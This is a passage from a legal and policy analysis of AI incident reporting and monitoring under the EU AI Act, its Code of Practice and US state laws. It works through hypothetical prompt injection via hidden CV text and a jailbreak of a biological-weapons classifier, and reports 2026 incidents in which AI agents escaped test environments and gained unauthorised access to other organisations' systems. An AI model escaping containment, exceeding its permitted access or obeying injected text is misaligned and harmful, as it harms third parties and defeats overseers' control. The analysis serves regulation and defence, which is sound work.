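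| Date | What the provider knows | Main duties | Report under Article 73? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A new technique works, with no known harm | Articles 9, 15 and 72; Article 20 if the system no longer complies or presents a risk | No |
| 10 March | Discrimination is possible, and the employer has found hidden text | Provider investigates; employer informs others and suspends use (Article 26) | As soon as a causal link is reasonably likely |
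| 14 March | The attack caused discrimination in Germany | Articles 20 and 73 | Yes, immediately |
| 16 March | The same discrimination occurred in three countries | Articles 20 and 73 | Yes, by 18 March if the infringement is widespread |

On 1 March, the technique is evidence of a flaw but has not led to any of the listed harms, so it is not a serious incident. The provider still has to assess the risk and decide whether the assistant's security remains appropriate. If it concludes that somebody could use the technique to exclude a protected group, it probably has to inform the authorities under Article 20, even though Article 73 does not require a report.

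Some harmful uses of the technique would still not have to be reported under Article 73. If an applicant used it only to take a better candidate's interview, that would be an incident in the ordinary sense, but losing an interview to someone who cheated is not in itself discrimination or another breach of fundamental rights law. The draft guidance confirms that Article 73 does not require incidents to be reported unless they are serious.

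By 14 March, the provider clearly has a serious incident. EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in hiring, and the draft guidance gives a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender as an example of such an incident. The provider should report at once, because it has established the cause. The final deadline is less certain. Fifteen days from 14 March would be 29 March, but Article 73 also mentions the deployer's awareness "where applicable". If the employer recognised the discrimination on 10 March and the fifteen days ran from then, the deadline would be 25 March, so a cautious provider would work to that date.

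The discovery in France and Spain probably shortens the deadline to two days, because the discrimination affects a group in three countries other than the provider's own. However, a provider might argue that discrimination in hiring is different from the draft's examples of collective interests, which are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions. It is safer to send an incomplete report by 18 March.

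Two parts of the draft guidance could weaken reporting. The first limits reports about fundamental rights to infringements that interfere with those rights significantly and "on a large scale", without giving a number. Six hundred rejected applicants would surely meet this threshold, but the first three might not. The threshold is meant to keep authorities from receiving reports that require no action. This is a sensible aim, but the Act's definition contains no such threshold, and acting on the first few cases is often the best chance to stop a new technique.

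The other passage limits causation to cases in which people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A provider might argue that it need not report harm from a completely new attack because the attack was unforeseeable. This argument would be weak for hidden text in a CV, a well-known kind of attack. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 15, which requires systems to resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. The final guidance should state that harm caused by an attack counts, however new the technique.

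After the provider reports, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the national authorities must notify the Commission immediately, so the Commission could notice the same technique in several countries. But Article 73 does not require anyone to warn other providers of recruitment systems, so a competitor with the same flaw might learn nothing from the report. The draft's passage on the Commission's role is a one-line note about an alert system.

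### Preserving evidence during a quick repair

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. This precaution is reasonable because a company that overwrites the faulty version may destroy evidence against itself, but the same change may also stop the attack.

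The article is fairly narrow. It concerns investigations, and the provider only has to inform the authorities, not get their permission. The draft guidance is broader and applies the rule to any change that could hinder the authorities' assessment. It mentions software updates and configuration changes to components involved in the incident, changes to log files, and disabling monitoring tools. On that reading, a new filter rule or a retrained detector could require prior notice, because each changes how the assistant handles the CVs that caused the harm.

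The delay can still be short. If the attack excludes 80 applicants a day, taking three hours to write to the authorities would allow about 10 more exclusions, while waiting seven days for a reply would allow 560. Article 73 sets the seven days as a deadline for the authority and does not require the provider to wait. A provider's lawyers could still advise it to wait until an official agrees, so the final guidance should make clear that this is not required.

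Investigators can still use the working copy that staff save when they confirm an attack after the system is repaired, which also reduces the conflict. The provider should make such a copy before every security update, not just after a serious incident. In the example, the provider may have repaired the assistant on 2 March, when nobody knew of any harm and Article 73(6) did not yet apply. Without a copy, the provider might have been unable to prove on 14 March what had happened to the applicants.

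A provider that rents its model from a developer through an API may be unable to make a complete copy, and the developer could update or retire the model during the investigation. The supply contract should therefore guarantee access to the affected version for long enough to investigate. If the provider can't preserve the system, it can still block the agency's account or pause the rankings while it contacts the authorities, since neither measure alters the model or its detectors.

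### When a repair needs a new conformity assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The definition does not distinguish between changes that improve compliance and changes that weaken it, so a major security improvement could count.

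The law does not classify particular repairs, but some are much more likely to qualify than others:

| Repair to the recruitment assistant | Is a new assessment likely? |
|---|---|
| Block the staffing agency's account | No, because the system does not change |
| Reject CVs that contain a known hidden line | Unlikely, if the rule affects few other CVs |
| Retrain the detector | Depends on what the provider planned and how the results change |
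| Replace the underlying model | Likely, unless the first assessment covered it |
| Use the assistant to decide on dismissals as well | Yes, because its purpose changes |

These are judgements about an invented product, and an authority could disagree. In its proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission listed guidelines on substantial modification among those it was preparing.

Reassessing a system after a large repair can reveal harms that a provider in a hurry to stop an attack could easily miss. For example, a retrained detector may wrongly flag CVs written in certain languages. If the assistant then rejects those CVs, the security repair has created a new form of discrimination.

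How long the assessment takes depends on who carries it out. The recruitment provider can do it itself, so it may need only a few days to repeat the tests and update the documents. A provider that needs a notified body may have to wait much longer, which could tempt it to choose a narrow filter rule over a thorough repair. It can disable the affected function while it waits, but its customers then have to go without it.

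The first assessment can describe how the provider will retrain the detector, which tests each new version must pass and how far the results may change. For example, the plan might allow weekly retraining if the new version still catches all the old attacks and wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless CVs, at about the same rate for different ethnic groups. An update within those limits should not count as a substantial modification. A plan that allowed any change the provider considered necessary would probably be too vague to have this effect.

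A recruitment system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 stays exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Its provider could add a filter rule without much risk of losing the exemption, but replacing the model with one that resists hidden instructions might bring the system under all of those rules, including a conformity assessment. The exemption spares providers from redoing finished products, but it also gives them a reason to leave an insecure design in place. The Commission could reduce this incentive by explaining which security repairs count as significant changes.

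### Missing guidance and standards

The Act required the Commission to issue its incident guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and accepted comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to have followed, and Latvijas Banka still described the guidance as a draft after the July amendments. Several passages in the published draft are unfinished. Providers can use it to prepare, but they should not treat its narrower interpretations as settled law.

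Guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the main requirements start to apply to recruitment systems. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisations. This flexibility makes sense for companies with very different products, but a provider that is unsure what to monitor and waits for the template will have little time to build the logs and detectors it needs.

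Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A cybersecurity standard would be especially valuable for Article 15 because it could specify how to test a system against adaptive attacks. Standards are voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways. Meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can also count as compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

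*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing from March, reported delays in publishing the standards, and in July lawmakers cited the delays as a reason for postponing the main requirements. It is unclear whether the cybersecurity standard is now final. Even a finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, each provider has to justify its own choice of tests and defences, and authorities in different countries may disagree about whether the same level of protection is appropriate.

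## The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models

Most chatbots and programming agents fall outside the high-risk rules, but the AI Act may still cover the models they run on. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products. The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

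Article 55 gives the provider extra duties to evaluate its model, partly by attacking it, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities. It must also keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

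Article 55 concerns only a small share of new techniques, because most, such as hiding a line in a CV to change one ranking, do not pose a systemic risk. It matters most for techniques that could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and does not mention jailbreaks. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A provider can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

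The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. TechInformed reported that Meta rejected the whole Code as too restrictive. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. The Safety and Security chapter is optional for some smaller signatories because they do not develop models with systemic risk, so being on the list does not prove that a company follows it.

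Meta still has to comply with Article 55 if it offers such a model in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. Meta would need its own evidence that its safeguards work and that it would notice if they stopped working. The AI Office will probably compare that evidence with the measures in the Code.

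The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update the threshold. Otherwise, the AI Office may have to spread its attention over many models that are no longer among the most capable.

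### Safeguards and monitoring

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example. Like Article 15 for high-risk systems, it sets no maximum acceptable success rate for attacks. But the Code requires signatories to test their safeguards with state-of-the-art techniques, and to consider how much people have already circumvented them and how likely that is to change. A provider that only tests against a fixed list of old jailbreaks would struggle to meet this standard.

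After release, Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring, to find out whether the model's risks have become unacceptable. It lists eleven example methods:

| Method in the Code | What it could reveal about a new jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Collecting users' feedback | Harmful answers that ordinary users come across |
| Reporting channels, possibly anonymous | Flaws that people would not report under their own names |
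| Forms for reporting incidents | Harm that a jailbreak has already caused |
| Bug bounties | Techniques that skilled people look for in return for payment |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | How the model's resistance compares with that of its competitors |
| Frequent dialogue with affected groups | Harm that the provider would not recognise by itself |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Techniques that people have published or are already using |
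| Support for scientific study of the model | Weaknesses that take months of work to find |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Patterns spread over many conversations |
| Information on breaches of the usage rules and the incidents that follow | Who uses a technique, and for what |
| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Signs of an attack that do not appear in the answer |

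This list is much closer to what security teams do than Article 72 is, because Article 72 names no methods. However, signatories only have to take the examples into account, so a provider could decide against bug bounties and still comply. None of the eleven methods measures how many attacks the provider's detectors miss.

A signatory must also monitor its model inside its own products. OpenAI, for example, must monitor its models in ChatGPT, but the Code does not clearly require it to monitor them inside another company's recruitment assistant. OpenAI must instead tell that company and users how to report serious incidents, which helps only if they notice the problem.

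### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. They must also provide access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), if it has one, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can compare that version's answers with those of the jailbroken product to see how much a jailbreak unlocks. Signatories need not provide this access for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

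The provider may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

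The limit of thirty business days (about six weeks) is demanding, given that Microsoft needed nearly five months to fully fix EchoLeak. The protection covers independent evaluators but does not clearly cover everyone who enters a bug bounty, so Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement for bounty participants may be compatible with the Code.

### A jailbreak of a biological safeguard

Suppose a signatory uses a classifier to stop its model from helping with biological weapons. On Monday 11 January 2027, an independent evaluator reports a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. The signatory confirms the jailbreak two days later and finds no sign in its logs that anyone else has used it.

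The provider first has to decide whether the risk is still acceptable. Every signatory must assess biological risks using tiers based on what a model can do, but each provider defines its own tiers, chooses the safeguards for each one and sets a safety margin that allows for people getting around them. One provider might reason that it expected an occasional jailbreak and can close this one within days, while another might decide that the same jailbreak makes the risk unacceptable. Measure 4.2 would then require the second provider to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead.

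Measure 1.3 concerns the provider's safety framework, which describes how the provider manages such risks. The provider must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. The Code gives the example of safeguards that have become "materially less effective". If a retrained classifier blocks the jailbreak and its variants by 15 January, the provider could argue that nothing material has changed, but that argument fails if the jailbreak exposes a weakness in the whole design. The Code does not specify how many successful attacks or days of exposure would make safeguards materially less effective.

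Under Measure 7.6, the provider must also update its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why releasing the model is justified, if the jailbreak has materially undermined that justification. The provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to write the update and must share it within five business days of managers approving it. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the provider acts in good faith and sends an interim report immediately. These precise deadlines are less useful than they seem because they start only after the provider has decided that an update is necessary and finished writing it.

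Measure 7.6 could delay a repair. If a deliberate change to the model triggers a Model Report update, the provider must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. Retraining the classifier probably would not count as such a change, because it doesn't alter the model's capabilities. Retraining the model itself might, although the provider could argue that the jailbreak triggered the update. The AI Office should confirm that the jailbreak counts as the trigger when a repair only strengthens a safeguard, since a full assessment could leave a dangerous jailbreak open for weeks.

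The jailbreak is not yet a serious incident, because it has harmed nobody. It might be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. That definition fits easily if the police stop someone who was following the model's instructions, and less easily if only an evaluator has seen those instructions. A near miss can be grounds for reassessing the framework or updating the Model Report, but it does not require its own incident report.

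The AI Office might therefore never hear of this jailbreak from the provider. Signatories normally send a new Model Report for their most capable models every six months, but they can skip it if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed. The evaluator could still publish after thirty business days, which, counted from 11 January and ignoring public holidays, end on 22 February. The provider could probably justify a longer delay for the working attack, but it would struggle to justify one for a general statement that the safeguard had failed.

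### When the jailbreak leads to harm

Commitment 9 requires signatories to track and report serious incidents. They have to look beyond their own logs to sources such as police reports, the media, research papers and incident databases. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
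| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of the model's parameters | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

Each deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The deadlines match those in Article 73, except that Article 73 has no five-day category.

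Suppose that on 1 March the police tell the provider that someone used the jailbreak to make a toxin, and that several people are seriously ill. The provider has until 16 March to report. If one of those people dies on 4 March, the ten-day limit applies. It probably still runs from 1 March, when the provider learned of the model's role, so the report would be due by 11 March.

The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the provider's response. The provider can add a root-cause analysis later, including the inputs that got past the safeguards and any related near misses. It sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the records for at least five years. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

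The records should help investigators if the evidence still exists. The Code warns that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the harm, and tells signatories to document relevant information beforehand. But it does not say how long to keep ordinary conversations. If the attacker obtained the answers on 20 January, a provider that deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days would have deleted them before the police called.

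Commitment 9 also does not require the provider to warn its competitors. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model may be grounds for a signatory to reassess its own, but this is useful only if the signatory hears about it. The AI Office could pass on a general description of the jailbreak, because signatories have to consider relevant information from the Office when they identify risks. That would give the EU a way to warn signatories about new techniques without changing the law.

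### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, gain access to models and evaluate them. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's parameters, its source code and the computers it runs on, including any access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This keeps the provider from learning the tests and preparing for them, but it also leaves a gap in the provider's security records. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.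 A provider that faces a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. It had sent its first formal requests by late September, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says they cover protection against security threats, independent testing and post-market monitoring. These subjects are sensible because the Code leaves so much about each to the provider. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called such requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

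The AI Office may not have enough people to do much more. In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had supported a safety unit of 100 and a total staff of 200. Sixty independent specialists on the European Commission's Scientific Panel can alert the Office to new risks. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

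### The agents that left their test environments

During 2026, agents at several laboratories escaped the environments in which their developers were training or testing them and reached other organisations' systems. These incidents were failures of containment, not new attacks on a deployed model. Stopping them required isolating and supervising the agents, and a better jailbreak detector in a product would not have helped. But the incidents are the first real test of the EU's reporting rules, which would also apply to harm from a jailbreak.

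In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

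OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it filed no incident report about RubyGems. The public learned of that case from independent researchers, who said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks. Soares writes that the Act required a report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require one. The Code's category for cyberattacks makes OpenAI's failure to report hard to defend if the researchers are right, but if OpenAI's account is correct, it may have had nothing to report. The same uncertainty would let a provider leave a jailbreak unreported if it considered the effects minor.

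*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

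On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December 2026).

The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these tests. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the exemption applies to both companies' tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is a product law built around placing things on the market. The Commission maintains that the duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. People familiar with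 the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission's position fits the purpose of Article 55, since a model can do large-scale damage before anyone sells it. But the wording of the exemption is a real obstacle, especially for models that a company never releases. OpenAI's technical report found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even such models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. Herbosch sits on the Commission's Scientific Panel, so company lawyers are not the only ones with this doubt.

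## What the United States and the United Kingdom require

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general AI law like the EU's or requires a conformity assessment for AI systems in general. A provider's duties after release depend on state laws, voluntary guidance, government contracts and the regulators that already oversee privacy, finance and other fields.

This leaves large gaps. If hidden text in CVs made the recruitment assistant exclude applicants from one ethnic minority, as in the EU example, discrimination law would apply in both countries, but no national law would require the provider to watch for such attacks or to report this one to an AI regulator. If the attack also exposed applicants' personal data, the organisation responsible for the data in the UK would have 72 hours to notify the Information Commissioner, unless the breach was unlikely to put people's rights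 at risk. Every US state has its own law on data breaches.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The main American laws on reporting AI incidents are state laws that cover only the developers of the most capable models. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, bring the Act into line with California's law.

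SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. New York's original bill also required a model to have cost more than $100 million to train, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the final version also defines large developers by revenue. The company that sells the recruitment assistant is outside both laws because it has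 not trained a model of this size.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
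| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* emphasises the 72-hour deadline as the difference between New York's requirements and California's. Developers will often have to report to New York before they understand what happened. A company with duties in both states will probably prepare one early report and send it to both, since California lets developers amend a report later. Members of the public can also report incidents to California through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* points out that the RAISE Act includes no private right of action, so the public cannot sue a developer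 under it.

California's SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report breaks the law without risking a fine under it.

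Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Both laws require reports of "critical safety incidents". SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
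- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

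This definition is so narrow that the developer would not have to report the biological jailbreak in the example from the EU's Code of Practice to California, although both state laws will be in force when the evaluator reports it in January 2027. The jailbreak does not expose the model's parameters, and it has hurt nobody. The only category that does not require harm is deception by the model, and in this case a person deceived the model. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

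The answer should be the same in New York, because its law now follows California's. It might have been different under the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. That version also covered the critical failure of a technical control and the unauthorised use of a model, if either provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A jailbreak that gets a model to give detailed answers about biological weapons could well have met that test. The Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules under the final Act, but it probably cannot use them to restore a category that lawmakers removed.

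One kind of jailbreak might still have to be reported before it hurts anyone. If an attacker's instructions make an agent hide its actions from the developer's monitoring while it works on a large cyberattack, the model is deceiving its developer, and the deception may show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The text does not require the model to have started the deception itself, so a cautious developer would report the case.

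Even a jailbreak that causes harm may not have to be reported. In the EU example, the provider learns on 1 March that the jailbreak helped someone make a toxin that left several people seriously ill, and the EU's Code gives it until 16 March to report. In California, the provider could argue that no catastrophic risk has materialised, because such a risk means harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor could reply that the harm came from the kind of help with weapons that the law is meant to prevent. If the prosecutor is right, the report is due by 16 March in California and by about 4 March in New York.

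SB 53 also did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now wants a stronger one.

Lawmakers could require reports of confirmed jailbreaks above a set severity and leave the rest to voluntary channels. Anthropic said on 12 June that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that unlock some information in specific circumstances. An emergency office would learn little from thousands of reports of such jailbreaks. But a universal jailbreak of a biological safeguard is rare, and the state could warn other developers if it knew about one. Lawmakers would first need a severity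 scale that companies and officials both accept.

### What the state laws require besides reports

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, and identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers must follow their frameworks, and California can fine those that do not. The law does not directly require them to monitor their models for attacks, but if a developer's framework promises to retest safeguards after every confirmed jailbreak, the state can enforce that promise. However, developers write their own frameworks, and the threat of fines gives them a reason to keep their promises vague.

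SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may break this rule if it tells the public that its biological safeguards work while knowing of an unrepaired jailbreak that defeats them. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The developer also may not punish employees who manage such risks for taking concerns to the attorney general, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The authorities could learn of a serious jailbreak this way even when the developer has no duty to report it.

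California's law is unlikely to slow down a repair. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but it can do so the same day and include it in the document it normally publishes with a model. Retraining a separate classifier probably does not modify the model. The developer needs no approval in either case, unlike an EU provider whose product requires a new assessment by a notified body.

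Reports to California do little to warn other companies. The reports are exempt from public records requests, which keeps working attacks and trade secrets confidential. Cal OES may share them with other parts of government but has no duty to alert developers whose systems have the same flaw. From January 2027, it must publish an anonymised summary every year. The summaries may help researchers study trends, but they will appear too late to warn companies about a technique that spreads within days.

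### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

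Congress has considered several ways to do that. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

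Neither draft has become law, so SB 53 still applies and developers should prepare for the RAISE Act to start on 1 January. If Congress overrides the states, much will depend on what replaces their reporting rules. A duty of care could help with new techniques, because a developer that ignored a known jailbreak might be liable for the resulting harm. But it would work mainly through lawsuits after the harm occurred, whereas under a reporting rule the government can learn of a problem within days.

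A developer could satisfy both California's and New York's reporting rules by following a single federal standard, if both states accept it. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. Davis Polk explains that New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives.

### Federal guidance and rules for agencies

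The main federal guide is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations should monitor how a system behaves in production and regularly look for unanticipated and emerging risks. Under "manage", they should have a post-deployment monitoring plan that covers user reports, incident response, recovery and changes to the system, as well as procedures for responding to previously unknown risks.

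A new adversarial technique is such a risk, so the framework covers most of the process from noticing an attack to repairing the defence. However, it leaves the method to each organisation and sets no deadlines, detection rates or retention periods. Two years after the framework came out, participants in the workshops for NIST AI 800-4 were still looking for standards to monitor against. The framework has practical force mostly because customers and regulators ask companies to follow it.

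Federal agencies have firmer duties when they use AI themselves. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it afterwards. Monitoring must look for harm to performance and security, including harm caused by changes in the system, its data or the way people use it. Agencies had a year to comply. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

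An agency that screened job candidates with the recruitment assistant would probably have to follow these practices. It would need the application provider's help, because the provider holds the full prompts and the record of which words came from the applicant. OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, therefore directs agencies to cover monitoring in their contracts. These contracts can create duties for companies that no AI statute covers, and a provider that builds better logs for an agency may also offer them to private customers. But the memoranda do not direct agencies to inform other users of the same product about a new technique, and they exclude national security systems.

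### Why the government withdrew two models

An executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It expressly creates no licensing requirement. It also creates a clearing house for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. Early access lets officials look for jailbreaks while the developer can still change the safeguards. It cannot reveal techniques invented later, so its value for monitoring depends on whether officials and developers stay in contact after release.

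Ten days after the order, the government acted against a released model without relying on any AI statute. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter cited national security but gave no specific concern. Anthropic understood that the cause was a possible jailbreak, and on 30 June it confirmed that the letter came after officials learned of Amazon's method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

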